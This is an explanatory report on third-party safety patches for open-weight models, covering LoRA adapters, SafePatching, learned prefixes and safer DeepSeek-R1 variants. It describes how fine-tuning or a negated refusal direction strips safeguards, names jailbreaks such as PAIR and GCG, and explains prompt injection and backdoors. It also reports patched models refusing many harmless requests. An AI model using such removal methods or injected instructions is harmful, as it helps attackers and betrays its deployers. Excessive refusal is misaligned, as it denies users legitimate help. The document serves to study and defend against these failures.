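# Should third parties distribute safety patches for open-weight AI models?

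## Open weights, safety patches and third parties

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Once people have downloaded it, its developer cannot recall their copies or change them remotely. When someone later finds a fault, a repair reaches those copies only if the people who hold them install it. A safety patch is a published change to a released model, intended to remove a hazard or restore a safeguard (a trained behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, that limits harmful use). The developer can publish one. In principle, a government, a competing laboratory, a university or a charity can too, but it is far from obvious whether these third parties should.

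### What a download contains

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights layer after layer, and outputs a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Differences in knowledge between models are almost entirely in the weights.

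OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors and produced 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. A single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can run the model. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run it.

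Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. The training program shows the model a piece of text, computes an error $L$ that measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every weight $w$ a little in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and repeats the procedure with a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers do this to their own models before release. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company sets out its sequence: fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses, then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well.

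Refusals come mostly from this late stage. They are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can change those weights again. If $W$ is the original weights and $W'$ is the weights after fine-tuning, then $W' = W + \Delta W$, where the difference $\Delta W$ is called the delta. Adding a safeguard and removing one both require finding a delta, but removal is easier. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, write in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work can undo the safeguards that current fine-tuning methods put in.

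People still have good reasons to want the weights file. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several: an organisation can keep sensitive data on its own premises, speakers of a poorly served language can adapt the model to it, and outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that runs a model for its own use or for others, also gets a base that no provider can change or retire, though this is also why a flawed model cannot be recalled.

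### A model OpenAI could take back and one it could not

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours, and users didn't have to do anything to get the older model back.

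Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They do not report that gpt-oss-120b had a defect like GPT-4o's, only that OpenAI could not have rolled back the release if it had. OpenAI knew this beforehand. It warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the released model to get past its refusals and that the company would then be unable to add mitigations "or to revoke access".

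A developer can still take weaker measures. It can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and publish a safer version in the hope that people switch to it. AISI recommends considering both. Neither measure changes copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues note that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas an open-weight update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

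This is why third parties come into the matter at all. With a hosted model, nobody but the owner can change what users get. With an open-weight model the developer has lost that privilege and stands roughly where everyone else stands: it can publish a fix and ask people to use it. It still has advantages, among them the training data, the engineers who know the model, and a name and download page that people already trust. They make the developer the natural first choice to write a patch, but an outsider needs no permission from its servers to write one too. (Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and there the host can swap the weights for all its customers at once. The number of copies that need a patch is therefore much smaller than the number of people who use the model.)

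### How capable the open models are

This matters largely because open models are capable. They are a few months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the gap in cyberattack skills by finding the closed model that each new open model could match and counting the months between the two releases.

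The researchers gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. They also tested the models in simulated company networks. In one, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. These results produced the headline estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The researchers trust the network result less because it rests on fewer test environments. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

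AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same while capabilities had risen. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well on three new and better defended networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. Barry's note for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar estimate using a different index and a different open model, GLM-5.3. The lag appears shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open model on 3 December had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

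For patching, an open-weight model's absolute level of capability matters more than its lag behind closed models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A model that can do this is worth repairing if a repair is possible. The lag is still useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI treats it this way for network defenders, and a patch maker could use the same months to collect tests and training examples for hazards that closed models already show, although it can't make the patch itself until the open model's weights are available.

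### Patches, replacement checkpoints and filters

A safety patch, in the strict sense, contains only the changes to a model's weights, as a delta or in a more compact form. The deployer applies it to the copy of the model it already has. A replacement checkpoint is a complete changed copy that the deployer downloads and runs instead of the original. The two can produce identical weights, but a replacement requires downloading the whole model again, which is about 60 gibibytes for gpt-oss-120b. A deployer that has fine-tuned the original also loses that fine-tuning by switching to a replacement, whereas it can at least try to apply a patch to its fine-tuned model.

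An external filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful, without changing the weights. Filters are useful, and developers sometimes publish them along with a model. But Casper and colleagues point out that a user who controls the machine can switch a filter off. Removing a change to the weights takes at least some effort, or a clean copy of the original model.

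One published method falls between these categories. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short prefix, a block of numbers that the deployer's software puts before every input, to make the model behave more like a safer reference model. For LLaMA-2, the prefix amounts to 0.003% of the model's parameters. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't strictly a weight patch, and a deployer can remove it as easily as a filter. But it ships as a small trained file, and a deployer's reasons to trust or distrust a weight patch would also apply to it.

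The word "patch" comes from software, and it makes models sound easier to repair than they are. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, observe that program code was designed for people to read and edit. A programmer can find the faulty line, change it and show the change to a reviewer, but a model with 116.8 billion weights has no such line. They judge that the methods that need little compute, unlearning (further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities) and safety fine-tuning, do not hold up well, and that a robust repair would probably require training the model again. If so, almost no third party could make a robust repair.

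### Who counts as a third party

A third party is anyone other than the model's original developer and the person or organisation running the copy. For gpt-oss-120b, third parties include AISI, a government institute; Z.AI, a rival Chinese company that makes the GLM models and has the staff and computers to fine-tune a model of that size; and FAR.AI, a non-profit that publishes tools for testing open models. The label depends on the model, so Z.AI is the developer when somebody wants to repair GLM-5.2. A firm that fine-tunes a copy for its own service is a deployer, but it becomes a third party when it publishes the change for other people's copies.

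Government institutes already do part of the job by testing models and publishing the results. In July 2026, four days before the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3 (the predecessor of K3.1 Pro), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and that it completed all 32 steps of a network attack in one of ten attempts. Unlike a published finding, a patch changes how other people's systems behave, and a bad one can break them.

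### Three hazards

What a patch has to achieve depends on who gets hurt and who is in a position to install it.

**Misuse.** The model may help its user harm other people. Refusal training is the usual safeguard, but it is often weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of the cyber tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A patch could strengthen refusals. Someone planning an attack has no reason to install it, but the user is often not the person who deploys the model. A company that offers a chatbot to the public does not trust all its users and wants its copy to refuse. The company may even have weakened its model's refusals without noticing, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can do this.

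**Dangerous knowledge.** A model may contain information about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, even if it refuses to provide it. FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures the *safety gap*, the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. Removing the knowledge would reduce what the stripped model can do, which strengthening refusals does not. OpenAI tried to keep some of this knowledge out from the start, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of gpt-oss. Only whoever trains the model can do that, so a third party has to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Even when the knowledge is truly absent, the protection is limited. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without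 the relevant knowledge answered questions about biological threats well once it had a text containing the answers.

**Failing the deployer.** Here the victim is the person running the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A web page might, for example, contain a hidden line telling an assistant to send its user's files to a stranger. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank its sources of instructions, with the system prompt at the top and the output of tools, including web pages, at the bottom. Such training helps, but it doesn't stop every attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that success rates for prompt injection were falling, but that skilled attackers still got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Backdoors are nastier. Somebody plants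 a hidden behaviour during training, and a particular phrase or pattern sets it off. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a few hundred malicious documents in the training data are enough to create a backdoor.

Software flaws are mostly hazards of this last kind, and people install software patches partly to protect themselves. Deployers have the same motive to install a patch against prompt injection or a backdoor, but the motive is weak or absent when the harm falls on strangers. This motive also partly answers the pessimism of Zingg and colleagues. Much of the fragility they describe arises because anyone with the weights can train a repair away, and a deployer who wants the repair will not do so on purpose. The repair must still survive clever inputs from outside and the deployer's own later fine-tuning.

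Whether a third party should distribute a given patch depends on several questions, which an engineer, a lawyer and a minister would each put in a different order. Does the patch work, and for how long once people try to defeat it? Does it fit the copies people run, many of which they have fine-tuned or compressed since downloading them? Deployers also need a way to tell whether they can trust a stranger's patch, since it could contain a backdoor. Enough deployers, and the right ones, have to use it. Someone has to be accountable if it breaks a hospital's system or fails to stop what its maker said it would stop. Even if all these conditions are met, someone still has to decide who should make the patch.

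## How a safety patch for model weights is made

To make a safety patch, somebody has to find a fault in a model, collect examples of it, train a change that corrects it, test the changed model for side effects and package the change as a file. For small models, training takes little computing time. Arif and colleagues trained their prefix for Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, in 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time. Testing for side effects is much harder, and it is the step where an outsider is at the greatest disadvantage.

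### From a fault to a set of examples

Researchers usually test a model for faults using a fixed set of prompts. HarmBench, for instance, is a public collection of harmful requests, and the share that a model answers is called the attack success rate. Testers often add jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. PAIR uses a second language model to rephrase the request repeatedly. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request.

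Fine-tuned models can have a different fault from the one a patch maker expects. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a dozen public variants of two small models before trying to repair them. The variants of Llama-3.2-1B had, on average, become somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. The variants of Qwen3-1.7B had instead become far too cautious. On harmless prompts chosen to provoke false refusals, the original Qwen model accepted 46% and the variants only 26%. Anyone who assumed that fine-tuning had weakened the Qwen variants' safeguards and published a patch to strengthen refusals would have made this problem worse.

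Once the maker knows the fault, it needs examples of the behaviour to change and the behaviour to keep. To restore refusals, it might pair harmful requests with polite refusals. It also needs ordinary questions with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse everything. Both kinds of example are easy to find in public datasets. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 5,000 harmless ones from WizardLM.

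### Deltas and low-rank adapters

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the whole model on these examples and publish the full delta, the $\Delta W$ in $W' = W + \Delta W$. The delta contains one number for every weight, so at the same precision it is as large a download as a replacement checkpoint.

A LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) is a small file that encodes the change to each weight matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices:

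$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the patch can act in, and the maker sets it much smaller than $d$ and $k$. A typical matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With $r = 16$, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, together 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. The deployer can keep the adapter as a separate file, which makes it easy to remove, or add $BA$ to $W$ once, which leaves the model's shape unchanged.

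A low-rank change can't express everything a full delta can, but it seems to be enough for refusals. Li and colleagues trained a single adapter per base model by alternating two steps. First they weakened the model's refusals slightly by fine-tuning it on harmful and harmless examples. Then they froze the model and trained the adapter to restore the refusals without making the answers to harmless requests worse. The adapter therefore had to work on versions of the model with different amounts of damage, and it restored refusals even after fine-tuning had changed all of the model's weights. They designed it for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights private, which is a much easier setting than open release.

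Han and Takahashi do without training altogether. They run about 6,000 public prompts through the developer's original model and record the list of numbers that each layer holds at the end of the prompt. They average these lists over the harmful prompts, subtract the average over the harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$ that very roughly encodes "something to refuse". The patch for a matrix $W$ is then

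$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

This is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, with $B = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v$ and $A = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v^\top W$. Because $v^\top v = 1$, its effect is easy to work out:

$$v^\top (W + \Delta W) = (1 + \lambda)\, v^\top W$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the part of the layer's output along $v$ grows by 20%, and the rest stays the same. For models of one to two billion weights, finding $v$ takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor.

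An attacker could also use the same file to remove a model's refusals. Setting $\lambda = -1$ removes the component along $v$, which is a known way to do this. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their adapters in stages, after a review for misuse. The added risk is probably small, since anyone who has the original model can compute $v$ just as quickly.

### SafePatching: two opposite changes

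Patches that strengthen refusals tend to make a model refuse harmless questions too, such as how to kill a Python process. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested SafePatching, an early attempt to fix weak and excessive refusals together, on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

They took one set of harmful questions with harmful answers and trained the model on it twice, in opposite directions. For the safety change they used gradient ascent, which reverses the sign in the usual training step, so that the error $L$ rises:

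$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Gradient ascent on harmful answers makes them less and less likely, so it is a crude form of unlearning. Subtracting the original weights $\theta$ from the result leaves a delta, $P_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{ascent}} - \theta$. A second delta, $P_{\text{comply}} = \theta_{\text{descent}} - \theta$, came from training normally on the same answers until the model complied with almost any request. An attacker would use the same training to remove the safeguards. The hope was that a small amount of $P_{\text{comply}}$ would correct the excessive refusals.

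If one simply adds the two deltas together, they interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues first keep a random fraction $p$ of the entries in each delta and set the rest to zero, because fine-tuning deltas contain a lot of redundancy and every extra entry risks damaging some unrelated ability. They also score each entry by its size multiplied by the gradient at that point, a rough estimate of how much the entry matters. The merge favours entries that rank among the most important for only one of the two changes, and fills the rest of the quota at random. The patched model is

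$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha \tilde P_{\text{safe}} + \beta \tilde P_{\text{comply}}}{p}$$

where the tildes mark the thinned deltas, dividing by $p$ makes up for the missing entries, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between safety and compliance. The maker has to tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each model.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 21% to 7.5% for requests that were not in the training data. False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 8% to 3.3%. The average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, from 40.35 to 40.42. Applying the compliance delta alone raised the jailbreak success rate to 86%, so a maker who published the two deltas separately would be distributing a tool for removing safeguards. Zhao and colleagues report a similarly good balance for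 their other three models, from the Llama-3, Gemma and Mistral families. They lacked the computing budget to test larger models, and gpt-oss-120b has roughly fifteen times as many weights as the biggest model they tried.

### Safety policy patching: a learned prefix

The prefix that Arif and colleagues train leaves the weights unchanged. A language model first turns each fragment of text, or token, into a list of numbers, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-2-7B. The prefix is 50 such lists, called virtual tokens. They act rather like a standing instruction, except that training sets their numbers, which need not correspond to any words.

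Training has two stages. First, a safer model answers a set of prompts, and the prefix learns by imitation: the training program adjusts it until the old model, with the prefix in front, gives those answers a high probability. Then comes preference training on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a good one $y_w$ from the safer model and a bad one $y_l$ from the old model. The loss for each pair is

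$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the old model gives an answer without the prefix, $\pi_{+}$ is the probability with it, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (a different quantity from the one in SafePatching) sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when adding the prefix raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. Both stages were necessary. Imitation alone left the model nearly as toxic as before, and preference training alone made its writing incoherent.

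To test toxicity, Arif and colleagues used prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, and counted a prompt as a failure if any of 25 continuations was toxic. The prefix reduced failures from 99% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 98% to 46% for Llama-3-8B. A written instruction to be safe reduced them only to 83% for Llama-2-7B. The exact figures deserve little weight, because other tests in the same paper found failure rates of 18% and 43% for the patched Llama-2-7B, though even 43% is a large improvement.

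Arif and colleagues measured gender bias partly by the share of sentences that contained words like "he" or "she" when the prompt gave no reason for them. With the patch, that share fell from around 30% to 1% or less in all three models tested. The models' underlying preference for one gender's pronouns fell less, and in Vicuna-13B hardly at all. In the refusal tests, the attack success rate on HarmBench dropped from about 70% to zero in three models. The patched models also withstood three kinds of jailbreak, though one of these, PAIR, was limited to five queries per request. The researchers had created the refusal fault themselves by fine-tuning the models to follow instructions without any safety examples. A fault found in a released model may well be harder to correct.

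The prefix makes the model's writing somewhat less fluent. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. In the toxicity tests, perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama-2-7B and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama-3-8B. In the refusal tests it rose from about 2 to about 9, but the safer models had the same perplexity as the patched ones to four decimal places, probably because both were producing the same stock refusals. Some sample outputs are more worrying than the averages. Asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched Vicuna-7B produced nearly the same description of a sociable, eager person both times. The description contained no gendered words, so it would get a perfect score on that measure of bias.

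Arif and colleagues imagine a vendor sending these patches to its own customers, but a third party could use the same method because the safer model only has to supply text. That model can come from another family. Llama-2-7B ended up less toxic when Aya-23 or Llama-3 supplied the examples than when a safer Llama-2 did.

If several third parties each published a prefix, deployers would have trouble combining them. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix and a bias prefix, the toxicity failure rate returned to 100%. Training one prefix on toxicity, bias and refusals in turn worked better, but the toxicity failure rate was back up to 85% by the end. Someone therefore has to train and test the combination as a single patch.

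### How large the file is

The size of the prefix is easy to check. Fifty virtual tokens of 4,096 numbers make

$$50 \times 4{,}096 = 204{,}800$$

numbers, or about 0.003% of the weights of Llama-2-7B. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 0.4 megabytes. Arif and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same toxicity data, which allows a direct comparison:

| Format, for Llama-2-7B | Numbers stored | Size at 16 bits | Reduction in toxicity |
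|---|---|---|---|
| Full delta | 6.7 billion | about 13 GB | not tested |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 40 million | 80 MB | 73% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 69% |
| Prefix, 50 virtual tokens | 204,800 | 0.4 MB | 69% |

The rank-16 adapter is almost 200 times larger than the prefix and works slightly better. The file that Arif and colleagues would ship is 4.71 megabytes, more than ten times the prefix's calculated size, perhaps because it includes other data. These differences matter little to a deployer with an ordinary internet connection, since even the 80-megabyte adapter is tiny next to the 13-gigabyte model.

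The formats differ more in speed. The adapters slowed the model down by 22 to 24% and the prefix by 2.5%. A deployer can avoid an adapter's slowdown by adding $BA$ to the weights, but this makes the patch slightly harder to remove. The choice of format therefore depends mostly on how well the patch works and whether the deployer's software can load it.

### Testing for side effects

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any test made up only of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three kinds of harmful material in succession and compared SafePatching with other methods. An unlearning technique called NPO cut harmful answers from 25% to zero, but the model then refused 99.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. With SafePatching, the model still gave harmful answers to 8% of the harmful prompts but refused only about 4% of the harmless ones, which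 makes it the better patch. Arif and colleagues report no comparable test for the models whose attack success rate fell to zero, so it is unclear whether those models also refuse harmless requests. They did check general knowledge for the toxicity patches. The two Llama models' scores fell by less than one point, while Aya-23's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

Han and Takahashi considered side effects when designing the patch. They used 15 public test sets to produce four scores: refusal of harmful requests, refusal of requests for help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. With one of their two preferred settings, the safety score of the Llama variants rose by 8.5 points and their acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1 points. A blunter version of the patch raised the cyber score of the Qwen variants by 26.8 points but cut their acceptance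 of harmless requests from 26% to under 5%. In variants of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, the preferred setting raised the safety score by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 points.

Some of this damage came from the choice of harmless examples. Han and Takahashi had taken them from the test sets for false refusals and general knowledge, so subtracting their average pushed the models away from answering that sort of prompt. When they used everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset instead, one Qwen variant gained 4.5 points of acceptance rather than losing 4.2. Its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6, so a maker who tested only for safety would have chosen the first patch, which was worse overall.

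Small differences in such scores don't mean much. Han and Takahashi had three language models judge each response and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22% of the responses, and relying on a single judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a measured loss. Han and Takahashi also took the test prompts from the same collections as those used to make the patch, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of requests. Anyone who publishes a patch based on a gain of two or three points should at least have people read a sample of the answers.

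### What an outsider has to do without

An outsider usually lacks the developer's original training data, internal tests, and knowledge of how the fault came about.

Lack of access to the model's training data is the smallest problem in making a patch. SafePatching needs the weights and a set of harmful examples. Safety policy patching needs text from any safer model. The rank-1 adapter needs the original model and public prompts, and Li and colleagues substituted public datasets for private ones. None of these methods requires knowing what was in the model's training data.

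An outsider that doesn't know the cause of a problem can correct the symptoms it has seen and miss related ones. In 2026, having a frontier model inspect the weights and rewrite them directly briefly looked like a promising alternative. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this with small networks. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), one such repair edited 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The repair was not a safety patch, and it probably fixed less than it appeared to. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that traced the gain to stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly, not to better mathematics. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026)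 found that fixed, scripted methods did about as well under several conditions, and *WeightBench* (2026) concludes that models still can't patch weights precisely enough to avoid collateral damage. For now, an outsider is better off making patches with ordinary training.

The most serious disadvantage for a third party making a patch is the lack of the developer's internal tests. A developer can compare the patched model with the original on the tests it used before release and on records of how customers use the model. An outsider has public benchmarks, which cover common uses fairly well but unusual ones hardly at all. The developer's tests can also miss problems, since OpenAI had them and still released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A deployer can partly make up for the missing tests by trying the patched model on its own work before switching over, and it would be wise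 to do the same with a patch from the developer.

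## Safety versions that third parties have released

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and by September Microsoft, Huawei, China Unicom and several university groups had released altered copies that they presented as safer. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The full model has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output (a process called distillation).

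### The faults in DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, roughly level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as better when a separate risk control system ran alongside it. A deployer that runs only the weights does not have that system.

Outside tests of R1's safety gave very different results. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 gave harmful answers to all 50 prompts, drawn from HarmBench. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the full R1 responded safely to 85% of the 310 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, another public collection, while the distilled models did so for only 19% to 55%. The measured gain from a patch will therefore depend a good deal on which test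 its maker picks. The weakness of the distilled models is better established. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026) still ranked them among the three most vulnerable families of open models.

R1 also avoided many subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. Microsoft considered this a fault and removed it with further training, while Huawei thought R1 did not avoid these subjects reliably enough.

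### SafeChain, RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1

A patch for a reasoning model needs training examples that contain reasoning, because training on answers alone can make the model much less useful. Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight distilled model on 40,000 requests with short, safe answers from GPT-3.5. Its share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 36% to 95%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39% to 14.5%.

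For their own dataset, SafeChain, they used the same requests with answers from a reasoning model. They took 50,000 requests, half of them harmless, from a public collection called WildJailbreak and had the 70-billion-weight distilled model answer each one five times. They kept a request only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, classified all five answers as safe, and then picked one answer at random. This left 40,000 examples. The programming score held up after training, but the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose only to 53%.

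Even that gain may be slightly overstated, since Llama-Guard both selected the training examples and graded the results, though its grades matched those of human graders 88% of the time. The tests also used only single questions in English. A deployer could get a much larger gain without a patch. When Jiang and colleagues inserted an empty chain of thought, so that the model had to answer at once, 99.7% of its responses were safe, but this gives up the reasoning that people download R1 for.

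Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used the full R1 as the teacher. They had noticed that R1 often complied with requests that its chain of thought had identified as dangerous. They prompted it with harmful requests and jailbreaks, adding an instruction to refuse whenever it detected a clear risk, and kept the 15,000 responses that contained a clear refusal. They then trained distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights on those responses. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful, and the largest model's score fell from 0.25 to zero. Under the PAIR jailbreak, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The average over five tests of mathematics, science, programming and truthfulness hardly changed.

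However, RealSafe-R1 often fails to answer harmless requests. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the share that the 7-billion-weight model answered in full dropped from 90% to under 10%. The 32-billion-weight model dropped from 94% to 79%. One of the RealSafe models refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan". Zhang and colleagues call this "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", a description that hardly fits the smaller model's result. They suggest that the cause may be the lack of harmless requests in the training data, and their comparison with SafeChain is consistent with this. The SafeChain version of the 8-billion-weight model answered 98% of the same safe prompts, more than the original did. But it refused the unsafe prompts in XSTest no more often than the original.

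*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has the best results of the three. Wang and colleagues began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates until 41,000 remained. They sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and wrote a policy for each. R1 then received each request with the relevant policy and reasoned about how the rules applied before it answered. GPT-4o scored every response out of ten on safety, use of the right rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000, balanced across categories and sources. Training an 8-billion-weight model on these 1,000 responses took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

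Training on STAR-1 raised the average share of safe responses across five distilled models by 40 percentage points and lowered the average score on reasoning tests by 1.1 points. The share of safe responses rose by 54.5 points in the smallest model and by 27.7 in the largest, because the largest was safer to begin with. Reasoning scores fell by 3 points in the 7-billion-weight model and rose by 1.3 in the 32-billion-weight one. On the same four safety tests, the 7-billion-weight model reached 93% with STAR-1 and 71% with the full SafeChain dataset, which is forty times larger. A small laboratory that chooses its examples well can therefore do better than one that collects more of them.

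STAR-1 also made models refuse too many harmless prompts, though less drastically than RealSafe-R1 did. Two of the trained models answered only 69% of harmless prompts on average. Adding harmless examples to the training set raised this to 78% but lowered safety by 3.7 points. A maker has to choose a balance between safety and answering harmless prompts, and a deployer might reasonably prefer a different one.

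Wang and colleagues published the dataset as well as trained models such as UCSC-VLAA's *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B*. The dataset may be more useful to a deployer that has already fine-tuned its copy, since it can train on the 1,000 examples instead of switching to another model. The release is limited to non-commercial research, which rules out many of the deployers that would want it. None of the three university projects repaired the full R1, but companies with far more hardware did.

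### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search service, altered the full R1 before Microsoft did. It made its version, R1 1776, only to remove Chinese censorship, so the model is not a safety patch in the ordinary sense. According to the company's account on Ollama, a site that distributes open models, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise these topics and used it to find 40,000 prompts in several languages, from users who had agreed to such use. It then trained R1 on factual answers.

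On its page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports testing the model on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts and says that its mathematics and reasoning stayed on a par with the original model's. The company reports no test of harmful requests.

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025 with two aims. It wanted the model to answer questions on blocked topics and to give fewer harmful answers. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, training used 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset, Tulu 3, and about 350,000 examples in several languages that Microsoft had developed on topics with reported biases. R1 itself wrote the reasoning and the answers for both sets. Microsoft then compared its version with the original and with R1 1776:

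| Microsoft's test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, all types | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
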